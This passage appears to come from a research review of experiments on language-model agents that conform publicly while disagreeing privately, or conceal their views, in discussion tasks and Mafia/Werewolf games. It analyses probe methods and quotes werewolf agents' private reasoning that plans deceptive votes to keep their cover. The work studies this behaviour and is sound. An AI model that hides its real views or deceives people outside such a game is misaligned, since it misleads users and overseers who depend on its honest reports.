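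The fruit vote therefore shows that some models respond to possible consequences, as a strategic agent would have to, but not that they weigh those consequences. It is also weak evidence of how much a model would sacrifice. A model gains nothing by voting for the apple, so the slightest worry about a review would be enough to change its vote, whereas a villager who votes for Alex may be letting a Mafia member go free.

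### Agreeing in public, disagreeing in private

A group can settle on a view that most of its members reject, because each thinks the others accept it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tested whether groups of language-model agents fall into it, using 100 scenarios on subjects such as office attendance, drinking on campus and a ban on petrol leaf blowers.

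Each group had 20 agents, 16 prompted with reasons to oppose a policy and four with reasons to support it. The opponents also read that most people seemed to favour the policy, and that their own goal was to share their thoughts while fitting in. Each agent first stated its view privately. Two rounds of discussion followed, with eight randomly chosen speakers in each.

Across eight models, the opponents conformed in public at rates from 64% for GPT-4o mini to 94% for Kimi-K2.7. These rates depend heavily on how YS scored the remarks. A program searched each public remark for words of opposition, such as "concerns" or "harmful", and words of support, such as "reasonable". It scored each remark from −1 to +1, with 0 for a remark that had no words from either list. Any score of 0 or above counted as conforming, so an opponent who asked a question or changed the subject was counted as going along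 with the policy.

The scoring can also misclassify a sincere remark. In the leaf-blower scenario, the opponents are assigned to find the goal understandable but object to the cost and the timetable. An opponent could truthfully call the goal reasonable and then object in words that are not on the list.

YS checked the program against human judgements for GPT-4o mini on all 100 scenarios. The program and the humans agreed in 82% of cases, but the humans found more conformity (70%, against the program's 58%), so the program undercounted it for that model. However, GPT-4o mini was the least conformist of the eight models, and the check does not show whether the program makes the same error with models that write blander remarks.

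To test whether the agents were just following instructions, YS removed the line about what most people seemed to think and replaced the goal of fitting in with a neutral one. Conformity then ranged from 52% to 92%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 92% to 52%, Kimi-K2.7 barely changed, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 79% to 89%. YS concludes that the conformity comes from the interaction, not the instructions.

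That conclusion is a little too strong. The prompt template has a separate line about who backs the policy, and the model that wrote 90 of the scenarios had instructions to use that line to make dissent socially risky. Removing the other two lines therefore reduces the pressure but doesn't eliminate it. However, the strength of the backing made little difference. Conformity averaged 88% when a few peers had casually mentioned the policy, and was no higher when a chief executive or a government had imposed it.

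After the discussion, agents from three of the models estimated what share of the group privately opposed the policy, which was actually 80%. The average estimates were 66% for GPT-4o mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi-K2.7. A villager in Mafia could similarly underestimate how many others share a suspicion. If several players suspect Casey but none speaks up, each may conclude that a vote for Casey is hopeless and vote for Alex instead. That would be tactical coordination based on a false belief about the other voters.

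### Agreeing in private, saying little in public

*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found a gap in the other direction. Ten agents running on the same model spent 16 rounds discussing a factual question, such as who wrote *The Kraken Wakes*. One or three of them were adversaries who kept asserting the same plausible but false answer. The rest had ordinary personas and were not warned about them. After every round, each ordinary agent answered the question privately, and another model labelled both the private answers and the public remarks.

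Without adversaries, 0.6% of the agents ended up with the false answer. One adversary raised the figure for ordinary agents to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. Huang and colleagues then looked at every turn an ordinary agent took after at least one adversary had spoken. With three adversaries, the agents privately gave the false answer in 51.6% of these turns but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7%.

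Most of the agents that had privately adopted the false answer avoided committing themselves. They ignored the claim in 37% of their turns, hedged in 21%, endorsed it in 34% and rejected it in 7%. Agents that still privately gave the true answer almost never endorsed the false one, but they openly rejected it in only 62% of their turns.

The wording of the probe might explain part of the gap. It asked for an answer based on the agent's knowledge and the group's discussion, so an agent might have summarised the conversation. Huang and colleagues therefore returned to a sample of the saved conversations and asked each agent for the answer it believed itself, telling it that it was free to disagree with the group. The share giving the false answer at the end fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%. They also asked what the group had concluded. Of the agents that said the group had settled on the false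 answer, 13.7% gave the true one as their own, which shows that agents could tell the two questions apart.

Agents changing their minds after hearing a later speaker can't fully explain the gap, because it remained when no other message came between an agent's remark and its probe. Also, 88% of the false answers recorded after a round were already there before it. A remaining weakness is that a model labelled the public remarks, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed implicit endorsements.

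Among agents that had held the true answer and spoke first in a round, 28% of those that endorsed the false claim privately held it by the end of the round, compared with 2% of those that corrected it. The endorsement came before the change of mind, but both could have had a common cause, such as the agent already wavering. If endorsing a false claim helps change an agent's mind, a probe taken after the vote will make some reluctant voters look as though the group had persuaded them beforehand.

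### Why the gaps point in opposite directions

The choice of models cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-120B took part in both experiments. It conformed publicly 92% of the time while holding an assigned opposing view in one, and in the other it gave the false answer as its own belief in 71% of final private answers. The designs differ in several ways:

| | YS | Huang and colleagues |
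|---|---|---|
| Source of the agent's own view | A line in its prompt | What the model already knows |
| Who argues for the other view | 4 supporters among 20 agents | 1 or 3 adversaries among 10 agents |
| Length of the discussion | 2 rounds, 8 speakers in each | 16 rounds, everyone speaks in each |
| When the agent gives its own view privately | Before the discussion | Before the discussion and after every round |
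| What counts as public agreement | Any remark that is not scored as opposition | Only an endorsement |

The two experiments scored conformity differently, which accounts for part of the contrast. In the second experiment, agents that privately held the true answer endorsed the false one in 2.3% of their turns. Counting every turn without a rejection as conforming, as the first experiment did, would raise that figure to 38%, still well below 64%.

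The source of the agent's view probably matters more. An assigned belief stays in the prompt, so the agent reads it again each time it speaks. Other agents can discourage it from expressing that belief but will struggle to erase it. Nothing in the prompt reminds a model of a fact it learned in training. When the agents in the second experiment answered a probe, their context included the last five rounds of conversation, with the false answer repeated throughout. The first experiment also has no later private answer that could reveal a change of mind, so an opponent whom the discussion had persuaded would count as conforming.

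The size of the apparent majority also differs. Opponents who keep quiet about their objections make agreement look more widespread and dissenters more isolated. Three adversaries among ten agents are a minority and can exert less of this pressure. Huang and colleagues compare their result to research on people, in which minorities change private judgements more than public behaviour. A model evidently does not need to face a majority to change its answer. When they paired a single adversary with a single ordinary agent, 46% of the ordinary agents ended with the false answer, compared with 39% in groups of ten on the same questions, though the difference was not statistically significant.

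The long campaign was mostly unnecessary. In five of the six models, half of the eventual effect appeared within one round, and about 80% by the fourth. The claim's constant visibility to the agents may matter more than persistence.

No experiment has varied these features one at a time. A useful next step would be to write the true answer into the agents' prompts as an assigned belief and otherwise repeat the second experiment. If the agents then kept their private answers, the source of the belief would explain most of the difference.

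Mansuri and colleagues measured both kinds of gap in one design. Their agents sat on a hiring panel, and each had private notes about two candidates. In every round an agent made a public recommendation and, in a separate call, a private one. The experimenters looked at rounds in which the visible majority disagreed with the agent's previous private answer. The withholding rate, *c*, is the share of those rounds in which the agent publicly sided with the majority. The internalisation rate, *a*, is the share of these concessions in which its private answer also moved to the majority's. A concession looks like persuasion if the private answer moved too, and is compliance otherwise.

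In their model of group discussion, a correct minority can overturn a wrong majority only if *c* stays below a critical value:

*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

Here *γ* is the rate at which agents that meet dissent move from a wrong answer to the right one, minus the rate at which they move the other way. If *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the group can recover as long as agents withhold their dissent less than about 55% of the time. If *a* is 0.1, that limit rises to about 86%. Withholding dissent does less harm when agents keep their dissenting view, because they can still voice it later.

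When the experimenters set the withholding rate to zero in four models, only the GPT-4o mini group gained more from discussion. In the other three models, the agents' private and public answers already agreed, so at least on this task, an agent that sided with the majority had usually changed its private answer too. Switching off reasoning before answering had no consistent effect on withholding, but it made agents less likely to adopt the majority's answer privately.

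### Weaker signals than an open majority

Players in Mafia often hint at a suspicion before anyone votes. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of hints with 480 workplace scenarios. Four agents each decided whether to approve a case, block it or send it for review. They then saw ambiguous comments that hinted at support for a wrong decision without stating a vote. The comments came with the scenario, and no agent had made them.

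When comments hinted at the wrong decision, accuracy fell in all nine models, by 13 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 48 for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 77% to 29%. Comments that implied no leaning lowered accuracy much less in most models, and Qwen 2.5 7B still scored 73%. Open recommendations for the wrong decision reduced its accuracy to 26%, so hints affected this model nearly as much as open recommendations did.

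The agents also guessed wrongly about what the others privately thought between 56% and 77% of the time, depending on the model. Sheshanarayana and colleagues point out that their overall figures do not show whether the wrong guesses and the wrong decisions occurred in the same cases, so the figures do not establish that one caused the other. The comments may also have persuaded some agents directly. Showing each agent the others' original decisions restored most models' accuracy, but those decisions were mostly correct, so they were useful evidence about the case as well as about the group.

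*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) varied the group membership of a model's peers. Twelve open-weight models answered questions with one correct answer after seeing seven peers agree on a wrong one. The models switched from their own answer to the peers' 13.3% of the time when nobody had a group label, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even meaningless labels had an effect. A model in "Group Blue" followed a unanimous Group Green only 4.2% of the time.

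A truthful ally helped Asch's subjects but did not help the models. An ally from the same group as the majority made no difference, and when the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other, conformity rose to 21.4%. Writing out their reasoning first did help the models, cutting conformity from 13.3% to 6.7% when there were no group labels. This is consistent with the hiring-panel result, because the models here could work out the answer alone, whereas most of the panel members lacked the notes they needed.

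The agents in the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues never talked to one another. Each chose four of 48 songs to read before recommending any. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents saw no running totals of earlier recommendations. This group provided a measure of each song's appeal to that model. Another 16 groups of 720 agents each saw the totals, and eight of them also saw the most popular songs listed first.

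The totals changed the recommendations of every model. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each group's choices moved from those of the agents that saw no totals. With songs in random order, the average shift was about nine times as large as in the experiment with people, though this comparison is also loose. Models that reason before answering shifted much less than the others, as did models with higher scores on a general ability test. The correlation between ability and the size of the shift was −0.85 when popular songs came first. Rates from older or weaker models may therefore overstate how much a stronger one would herd. The researchers did not probe the agents privately after showing them the totals, so the experiment cannot show whether the agents had come to like the popular songs or were only recommending them.

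### What carries over to a vote in Mafia

These experiments show that a model can go against its own stated view without a secret role or any threat of elimination, so a bandwagon vote alone is not evidence of deception. The experiments do not give a general rate of herding, since the figures range from 0% to 100% depending on the model, the question, the other agents and what counts as conforming.

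Many of the agents in the larger discussions hedged, asked questions or said nothing about the claim. A villager can do that while the group is talking, but not when it has to vote for Alex or Casey. Its vote might then reveal a false belief or an honest disagreement that it had kept quiet about. Neither set of results predicts which would happen.

A villager's suspicion is also more like a disputed fact than an assigned belief, because it comes from reading the discussion and the prompt doesn't restate it when others challenge it. A Mafia member who keeps accusing an innocent player resembles one of the adversaries who repeated a false answer. A villager whose notes are several speeches old may well have changed its mind since writing them. However, the villager has an advantage over the ordinary agents in that experiment because it knows that somebody is lying, while they had no warning.

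The most useful comparison would put the same model in the same positions with and without a role. Suppose it joins the majority against its own view in 60% of positions without a role and 80% with one. If its choice in each position is stable, at least 20 of those 80 percentage points come from positions where it would have dissented without a role. At most 40 points do, because it dissented in only 40% of positions without one. Between a quarter and a half of its votes against its own view therefore depend on its having a role. If the rates were 90% and 92% instead, the range would be only about 2% to 11%.

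The game also gives players a reason to coordinate, so not every vote that depends on it is concealment. Some of the other votes may still be concealment, because an agent might deliberately hide its view with a vote it would have cast without the game.

A vote's benefit to the voter does not establish the motive either. In the games reported in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026), more compliant models tended to do better, and the paper suggests that an unobtrusive style may help a model in an adversarial role blend in. A Mafia member that votes with the crowd out of habit would get the same protection as one that does so deliberately.

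## Votes compared with recorded suspicions in Mafia and Werewolf

Researchers who record a whole game can compare each vote with the suspicion the same agent reported moments earlier. MafiaScope allows a close comparison because it sends private probes to a copy of each agent's conversation right up to the vote. One probe has the agent rank the living players by suspicion, and another has it name each player's role and give its confidence from 0 to 100.

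### How often votes match the last private answer

Karpov and colleagues used the tool in 30 games that DeepSeek agents played in Russian. They compared each vote by a player outside the Mafia with the top name in that player's last ranking. The two matched in 176 of 204 votes (86.3%) and differed in the other 28. Voters choosing at random among the other living players would have matched in about 48 votes (23.5%).

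If the rankings reflect what the agents believed, at most 14% of these votes went against the voter's own belief, whether through normative conformity, coordination, concealment or error. This figure excludes persuasion, because when an agent has already come to suspect the crowd's target, its vote matches its ranking.

Some of the recorded suspicions had little basis. In the opening round, 91.6% of the agents' role guesses were "Unknown", but the ranking question still required them to rank somebody first. An early vote may therefore match the ranking only because both went to the player mentioned most recently. By the second round, agents correctly labelled living Mafia members 62.5% of the time, up from 1.5%.

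### Would the agent give the same answer twice?

Private questions, or probes, would be of little use if they changed how the agents played. Karpov and colleagues searched 113,794 messages that acting agents had read in 471 games and found no trace of the probes. They also compared games with and without probes. The Mafia won 84 of 120 games with probes and 89 of 120 without, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 15 points lower with probes to 7 points higher. The search is the stronger evidence, because the comparison could miss a moderate effect and measured wins rather than votes.

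A more serious problem is that an agent may answer differently when asked again. Karpov and colleagues took nine saved positions and repeated the probe five times in each. Of the 90 possible pairs of answers from the same position, 42 (46.7%) disagreed. Most of the variation came during introductions and night actions, so this figure probably overstates the noise when agents vote. In an earlier version of the paper, which reported results from 40 saved positions, repeating the probe changed the top suspect 65% of the time in the opening round, when agents suspected everyone about equally, and 21% of the time in the next round.

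Even modest noise can make an agent's vote differ from its stated suspicion. Suppose an agent would name Casey in 92% of repeated calls and Alex in 8%, and its vote is one more call. The vote and the last private answer would then differ with probability 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%. Karpov and colleagues observed 13.7%. Two private answers from this agent would also disagree about 15% of the time, less than the 21% in the earlier version of the paper.

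Random variation could therefore account for all 28 mismatches, but the 21% comes from other games, and agents may answer more consistently just before a vote. Anyone who wants to explain a particular mismatch should first repeat the question several times at that point in the game. If the agent names Casey every time and then votes for Alex, random variation is unlikely to be the cause.

### Bailey votes with the crowd

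Karpov and colleagues follow one first-round vote message by message. Six players survived the first night: Alex, Bailey, Casey, Finley, Gray and Logan. This Alex and Casey are not the ones in the seven-player example. Logan and Finley, who were Mafia, both criticised Gray's interpretation of the night's events, and later speakers raised similar concerns.

| Point in the game | What the six players privately answered, or did |
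|---|---|
| Before Logan's message | Three ranked Alex first, two Gray and one Casey |
| After Logan's message | Four ranked Gray first and two Logan |
| After Finley's message | Five ranked Gray first |
| The vote | Five voted for Gray, and Gray voted for Bailey |

These rankings include those of the two Mafia members, who may have answered strategically.

Bailey first responded to Logan's attack by ranking Logan as the top suspect, then switched to Gray after Finley spoke and later voted for Gray. This was a bandwagon vote, but it matched Bailey's recorded suspicion. Because the ranking changed before the vote, Bailey's belief seems to have changed too. If so, Bailey may have treated two teammates as independent witnesses.

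Bailey's other private answer complicates this. When asked about roles, Bailey still called Gray a villager, and its confidence fell only from 80 to 75. A top suspect can be more likely innocent than guilty. But two of the five players other than Bailey were Mafia, so the probabilities Bailey assigns them should add up to 2, an average of 40% each, and the top suspect must be at 40% or more. If Bailey were really 75% sure that Gray was a villager, Gray's probability of being Mafia would be at most 25%, too low for Gray to be the top suspect.

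The contradiction disappears if Bailey's 75 really meant 60 or less, which is plausible. In the 30 Russian-language games, role answers with a stated confidence of 80 or more had an average confidence of 89.6%, but only 61.4% were correct. Bailey may have thought Gray was the most likely suspect without being sure about any of them.

Bailey may instead have taken the ranking question to be about who looked suspicious to the group. Gray would then come first because everyone was discussing Gray, and Bailey's vote would be closer to compliance than to persuasion. To distinguish these readings, a researcher could ask whom Bailey would remove if the decision were Bailey's alone.

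### Gray votes alone

In its last role answer before voting, Gray correctly labelled Logan as Mafia and labelled Bailey as a villager. Gray then ended its next message with a vote for Bailey. No other player voted for Bailey, so this cannot have been a bandwagon vote.

Most of the usual explanations fit this vote poorly. No majority had formed against Bailey that could persuade or pressure Gray. Coordination would make sense only if Gray expected others to turn on Bailey, and none did. Gray might have wanted to hide its suspicion of Logan, but hiding it could do little for a player whom all the others were about to vote out. The remaining possibilities are that Gray failed to act on its belief or had a motive outside the usual five, such as retaliating against an accuser.

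The mismatch is also less certain than it looks, because Gray's suspicion comes from the role question and not from the ranking, and Bailey's answers show that the two can differ. If Gray ranked Bailey first while labelling Bailey a villager, Gray's vote matched its ranking, as Bailey's did.

Gray was under suspicion, but agents also expect suspicion that isn't there. In 5,301 comparisons from the 30 Russian-language games, agents predicted 1,105 times that another player suspected them, but the other player's role answer showed such a suspicion only 420 times. An agent that overestimates the danger would set *r*, the added risk from dissenting, too high and would hide its suspicions more often than it needed to. The gap depends partly on the scoring. A suspicion counted only if the other player labelled the agent as Mafia with a confidence of at least 50, so an agent that correctly sensed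 a milder suspicion would count as wrong.

### What replaying a saved game could settle

MafiaScope can save a game and resume it from the same point with a different message. Karpov and colleagues did this for 11 votes from five games. For each vote, they had the model generate 500 alternative messages and chose 19 that differed widely in wording and target. They then continued the game once from each of these 19 messages and once from the original.

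Eight of the votes were chosen because the target was innocent, and the villagers won only 9 of the 160 continuations from these. Whether the voter had correctly named a Mafia member beforehand made little difference (3 wins in 60 if so, 6 in 100 if not). The villagers won 17 of the 60 continuations from three votes picked at random. In one position, the original message led to a Mafia win, while three of the 20 versions led to a win for the villagers.

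These replays concern the effects of a vote rather than its causes, and they are weak evidence even about the effects. The wording and the target changed together, so either could explain a different result. Each version was continued only once, so the difference could also be due to chance.

A researcher could learn more about Gray's vote with the same tool by returning to the point just before Gray's message and having the model generate it again many times. If the votes scattered, Gray had no settled reason to choose Bailey. If nearly all went to Bailey, the cause was stable, although it could still be a repeated error. Karpov and colleagues already have data of this kind in the 500 alternatives they generated for each of the 11 votes, but they sampled at temperature 1.2, which makes a model's output more varied, so the data would exaggerate the scatter.

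The researcher could remove Finley's message and see whether Bailey's ranking and vote both stayed with Logan. Making the ballot secret from the same point would show whether Bailey's vote depended on others seeing it. Only changes like these, with the probes left on, would help identify a motive.

Replays also require the same model, which a company's online service does not guarantee. The earlier version of the paper reports that the Mafia won 17 of 30 games in one DeepSeek batch and 31 of 32 in another. One possible reason is that the model changed while its name stayed the same.

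### A belief kept outside the agent

Gao and colleagues analysed a much larger set of games, 1,080 of Werewolf, but the beliefs recorded in them came from a rule-based tracker and not from the agents. The agents, all running on one DeepSeek model, took the action that these beliefs suggested only about 21% of the time. This figure therefore measures something different from MafiaScope's 86%.

For each agent, the tracker holds a probability for every role that each other player might have. It updates these after events such as a public claim, a vote or a death, using only what that agent could see. The update works on the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a player has a given role:

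new log-odds = old log-odds + *w* × *d* × *c*

Here *w* is the weight of that type of event, *d* is the direction it points, and *c* is the credibility of the player it came from. Suppose Alex has a 30% chance of being a werewolf and someone accuses Alex. If *w* is 0.8 and *d* and *c* are both 1, the accusation raises that chance to 49%. If the accuser is only half as credible, the chance rises to 39%. Gao and colleagues set the actual values by hand and do not claim the results are accurate probabilities.

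The tracker does not use the full text of the discussion, so an agent can have good evidence that the tracker misses. Suppose an agent suspects Casey for contradicting an earlier remark, while the tracker still ranks Alex first because of the accusations. A vote for Casey would differ from the tracker's ranking but match the agent's own suspicion, and a vote for Alex would do the opposite. Comparing votes with the tracker therefore cannot reliably show whether an agent voted against its own suspicion.

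The 21% also mixes the two sides. In most of the games the software showed agents a summary of the tracker's beliefs, and in some it showed this to one side only:

| Who saw the tracker's beliefs | Actions matching the top suggestion | Top suspect really was a werewolf | Games won by the villagers' side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 21% | 69% | 39% |
| Villagers' side only | 37% | 49% | 25% |
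| Werewolves only | 9% | 90% | 31% |

When only the villagers' side saw the beliefs, agreement rose to 37%. Even then, agents had little reason to follow the tracker. On average, it assigned real werewolves a probability only about four percentage points higher than everyone else. Its top suspect was a werewolf about half the time, while a random choice at the start of the game would be right three times in eight. An agent could therefore ignore the tracker without conforming or hiding anything.

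Gao and colleagues tried to raise agreement by telling agents more forcefully to follow the tracker's top suggestion. In two sets of 80 games, agreement rose only from 25% to 28%. The villagers' side won 41% of the games without the stronger instruction and 36% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Gao and colleagues suggest that the tracker often produced no clear top suggestion for the agents to follow.

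Showing the beliefs did seem to affect the games in some other way. In 200 paired games, the villagers' side won 20.5% when nobody saw the beliefs and 39% when everyone did. An agent could use the beliefs to rule out suspects, or speak more cautiously because of them, without voting for the top suspect. But the villagers' side also did better when only the werewolves saw the beliefs than when only the villagers' side did, and Gao and colleagues do not establish the cause.

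### Which werewolf votes count as deviations

The last row of the table is relevant to the paper's example of a strategic deviation, a werewolf that votes against a teammate to look innocent. When only the werewolves saw the tracker's beliefs, its top suspect was a real werewolf 90% of the time. Gao and colleagues explain that this figure is inflated because werewolves know their teammates. The suggested target was therefore usually a teammate, and werewolves acted on the suggestion only 9% of the time.

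The suggestion does not seem to account for the agent's role. Under the role-dependent baseline, the paper's example is a deviation, but the paper's own measure would count it as agreement. The pooled 21% is low partly because the measure counts ordinary werewolf play as deviation.

Gao and colleagues propose their three classes (harmful deviations, justified overrides and strategic deviations) for people reviewing individual cases, and leave automatic classification to future work.

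The classes measure the quality of a decision more than its motive, as the example of the villager who suspects Casey and votes for Alex shows. Suppose that the tracker also ranks Casey first. The vote looks like a harmful deviation if Casey is guilty, but like a justified override if Alex is guilty and the discussion contained good evidence of it. In either case, the villager might have been persuaded or intimidated. Herding has no class of its own, and only the strategic class refers to a motive. That class can overlap with the others, since a strategic vote may also do harm.

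Garbled or illegal replies explain almost none of the low agreement. In the 200 games where both sides saw the tracker's beliefs, the software had to replace such replies with its own action in only 28 of 11,724 decisions (0.24%).

### Do accusations change beliefs or only votes?

Bailey's ranking moved after two accusations. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how typical this is, using 1,224 messages from 200 seven-player Werewolf games between language models. Each message either voiced a suspicion of another player or accused one outright. The model under test took the position of a surviving player on the villagers' side and read everything before the message. It rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly on the villagers' side) to +3 (strongly on the werewolves' side). It then read the message, along with its own earlier ratings,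 and reported how far its belief about each player had shifted, also from −3 to +3.

The test covered 40 configurations of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. After a direct accusation, suspicion of the accused rose by 0.98 on average if the accuser was on the villagers' side and by 0.74 if the accuser was a werewolf. A voiced suspicion had about half that effect or less. The models were not about to vote and were under no social pressure, so accusations change the beliefs that models report as well as their votes.

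The size of the change depended on how much the model already trusted the accuser:

| Average rise in suspicion of the accused | Accuser on the villagers' side | Accuser a werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, trusted accuser | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Open-weight models, distrusted accuser | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Six leading commercial models, trusted accuser | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Six leading commercial models, distrusted accuser | −0.46 | −0.62 |

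Yang and colleagues conclude that models tend to accept a trusted player's accusation without considering that the player may be mistaken or lying. The nearly equal shifts for trusted villagers and trusted werewolves do not establish this. An observer that trusts two players equally cannot tell which one is lying, so it should react to both in much the same way. Any mistake would have come earlier, when the model decided to trust a werewolf.

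The reaction to distrusted accusers is harder to defend. On average, the open-weight models became slightly more suspicious of the accused and less suspicious of the accuser. But among models with at least 30 billion parameters, an accusation from a distrusted werewolf slightly lowered suspicion of the accused. The six commercial models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, became clearly less suspicious of anyone a distrusted player accused.

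The method may inflate the shifts, because asking a model how far its belief has moved can prompt it to report some movement. Still, zero was the most common answer in every size group. Yang and colleagues also point out that showing a model its earlier rating may keep its new rating close to the old one. Researchers could instead ask for the two ratings separately, but the model might then reassess the whole game rather than the one message.

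These results make persuasion a plausible explanation whenever a villager votes for someone whom a trusted player has accused. But if the villager distrusted all four of Alex's accusers and runs on one of the stronger models, the accusations should have made it less suspicious of Alex, so a vote for Alex would need another explanation.

*Helmsman of the Masses?* (Du and Zhang, 2024) measured how a speech changed votes in Werewolf. It made one player the Sheriff, who speaks last and recommends whom to eliminate. The other players cast a trial vote just before the Sheriff spoke and a real one afterwards. Between 4% and 15% of them switched to the Sheriff's choice, depending on which model played the Sheriff. The rate was 8% for eight students who each played five games with language models.

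The Sheriffs ran on models that are long out of date, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The before-and-after design remains useful, but a trial vote, like any vote, may already reflect conformity or calculation. Some players would also have changed their votes without hearing any speech. Du and Zhang would have needed a second trial vote with no speech in between to measure how many.

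### Compliant models and mixed games

Some models may join a majority partly because they are more compliant than others. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* scored models with a 70-item questionnaire, from 0 for fully compliant to 100 for fully persuasive, then had them play eight-player Werewolf. When roles were assigned at random, the more compliant models won 54% to 57% of their games, while the moderately persuasive ones won 40% to 51%. The more compliant models also survived slightly longer and identified roles more accurately.

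The questionnaire probably does not measure compliance. Many items ask what research has found about persuasion, such as which six principles best influence people, so a low score could mean that a model knows less about the subject. All the models scored between 86.0 and 94.6, so the "compliant" ones were only a little less persuasive than the rest. The results concern winning and surviving, so they do not show whether the "compliant" models voted against their own suspicions more often.

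The study also included 20 games in which one human played with seven models. The human's side won 7 of 10 games when the human was on the villagers' side and 8 of 10 when the human was a werewolf. The published transcripts are more informative than these totals about mismatches between votes and recorded suspicions.

In one game, the human was a werewolf who falsely claimed to be the seer and urged the group to eliminate player 4. Player 6, a villager running on Gemini 3.5 Flash, promised its support and suggested that everyone vote for player 4. Player 5, a villager running on Claude Sonnet, also said it suspected player 4. Both then voted for player 7, who was eliminated with four votes to player 4's three. The next day the human asked player 6 why it had not voted for player 4. Player 6 had already spoken that day and died the following night, so it never answered.

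The two villagers' votes created the majority against player 7. Without them, player 7 would have had two votes and player 4 three, so the villagers did not join a bandwagon, even though they ended up on the winning side. Comparing a vote with the final count therefore requires subtracting that vote first, and needs care when several players switch together. Coordination does not explain the result well either, because player 4 would have been eliminated by five votes to two if both villagers had voted as they had spoken.

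On the second day, the same two villagers said they sided with the human, then both voted to eliminate the human. These votes were good because the human was a werewolf, and they might pass for justified overrides in Gao and colleagues' terms. The transcript contains no reason for either change.

The bandwagon label fits a vote in another game. Player 5, again running on Claude Sonnet, complained that player 4 had suddenly followed the human in attacking player 7, and called this kind of bandwagon agreement suspicious. It then voted for player 7, as did three of the other five players. The human and player 4 were both werewolves, and player 7 was a villager.

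In these games, each agent also kept a private table of how much it trusted every player, and the software asked it to update the table and choose a vote in the same reply. The table from that round would show whether player 5 still trusted player 7 more than player 4. If so, player 5 voted against its own recorded view. Otherwise, it may have changed its mind, or it may have chosen its vote first and filled in the table to match. A private probe just before the vote would help distinguish these two explanations.

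## Votes cast to conceal a role or avoid suspicion

If player 5's table did show that it still trusted the player it voted for, we would know that it had voted against its own view, but not that it was hiding anything. To call the vote concealment, we need evidence that the agent chose it because of what the others would think. Such evidence can take three forms:

- The rules give the agent a motive. For example, players who dissent may become targets, or a vote against a guilty player may earn trust.
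- The agent recorded a plan to hide something before it voted.
- The agent votes differently when researchers take the motive away and leave its suspicions unchanged.

A motive alone is weak evidence that an agent voted to conceal its role or avoid suspicion, because even a werewolf that votes at random has a reason to look innocent. A recorded plan is better evidence, although a model can write down a reason that had no effect on its choice. A changed vote is the best evidence because it does not depend on the agent's own account. None of the studies below provides all three for the same vote.

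### Werewolves that explain a vote against a partner

Foaster, a company that develops AI agents, runs a Werewolf benchmark with six players, two of them werewolves, and records the agents' private thoughts alongside their public statements. Anyone who loses the vote reveals their role, so a werewolf gains more by joining a vote against a doomed partner, because the others soon learn that the target was a werewolf.

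In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash played both werewolves, Grace and Oscar. Nearly everyone had decided to eliminate Oscar, and Grace voted for Oscar too. Grace reasoned privately that "my single vote won't save him" and that joining the majority would protect its cover. The earlier inequality implies that even a small risk from dissenting justified joining the majority.

The rules give Grace a motive for this vote, and the recorded reason matches it. But Grace might have joined the majority even without that motive, because Foaster describes Flash as following the crowd both as a werewolf and as a villager.

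Two Kimi-K2 werewolves, Mona and a different Grace, voted for each other. Grace wanted to distance itself from Mona and look decisive. Mona was certain to lose and its role was about to become public, so it voted to hide Grace's role, reasoning that the village would later doubt that a werewolf had voted for its own partner. A test for self-protection alone would miss a vote like Mona's.

It is less clear whether Grace reasoned before or after deciding how to vote. Its reasoning mentions five votes against Mona, but only five players besides Mona were alive, including Grace. Grace was therefore counting its own vote, either as a forecast or because it had already decided. If it had already decided, its stated reason is weaker evidence than a plan that led to the vote would be.

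A recorded plan may also make no sense. A werewolf running on Qwen3 was about to be voted out and repeatedly tried to vote for itself, which the software blocked. In its private reasoning, it called this "a powerful deception" that would earn it credibility, although credibility is of little use to a player about to be eliminated. It may have been trying to deceive the others, or it may have made a mistake and used a familiar idea about strategy to explain it.

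Another Qwen3 werewolf, Charlie, publicly accused its partner Liam after Liam let slip that it knew whom the werewolves had targeted. Charlie called this a "massive red flag" and put its intention to vote for Liam at 70%. Foaster interprets the accusation as a calculated betrayal. This is plausible, but a villager who had noticed the slip would have said much the same. Without a private thought from Charlie, the speech is weaker evidence than Grace's explanation for voting against Oscar.

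Voting against a fellow werewolf also becomes less useful when other players expect it. In one game, a witch running on Grok-4 saw that Oscar had supported the elimination of Eve, who turned out to be a werewolf. The witch treated that support as a common werewolf trick, poisoned Oscar and won the game for the village.

### How often werewolves vote for a partner

Foaster gives examples of partner votes but does not count them. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) counts them. It tested ten models on 22 games, including a six-player version of Werewolf with the same special roles. One model controlled both werewolves and another controlled the whole village. The table below comes from 270 of these games.

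| Model | Votes cast as a werewolf | Share cast for a living partner | Share of its village votes cast for a werewolf | Same share if villagers voted at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 58 | 0% | 77% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 3% | 76% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 8% | 67% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65 | 8% | 65% | 41% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66 | 9% | 63% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 62 | 13% | 59% | 40% |
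| Gemma 3 4B | 74 | 23% | 36% | 42% |
| Qwen3 4B | 74 | 1% | 37% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85 | 11% | 35% | 43% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 74 | 36% | 16% | 43% |

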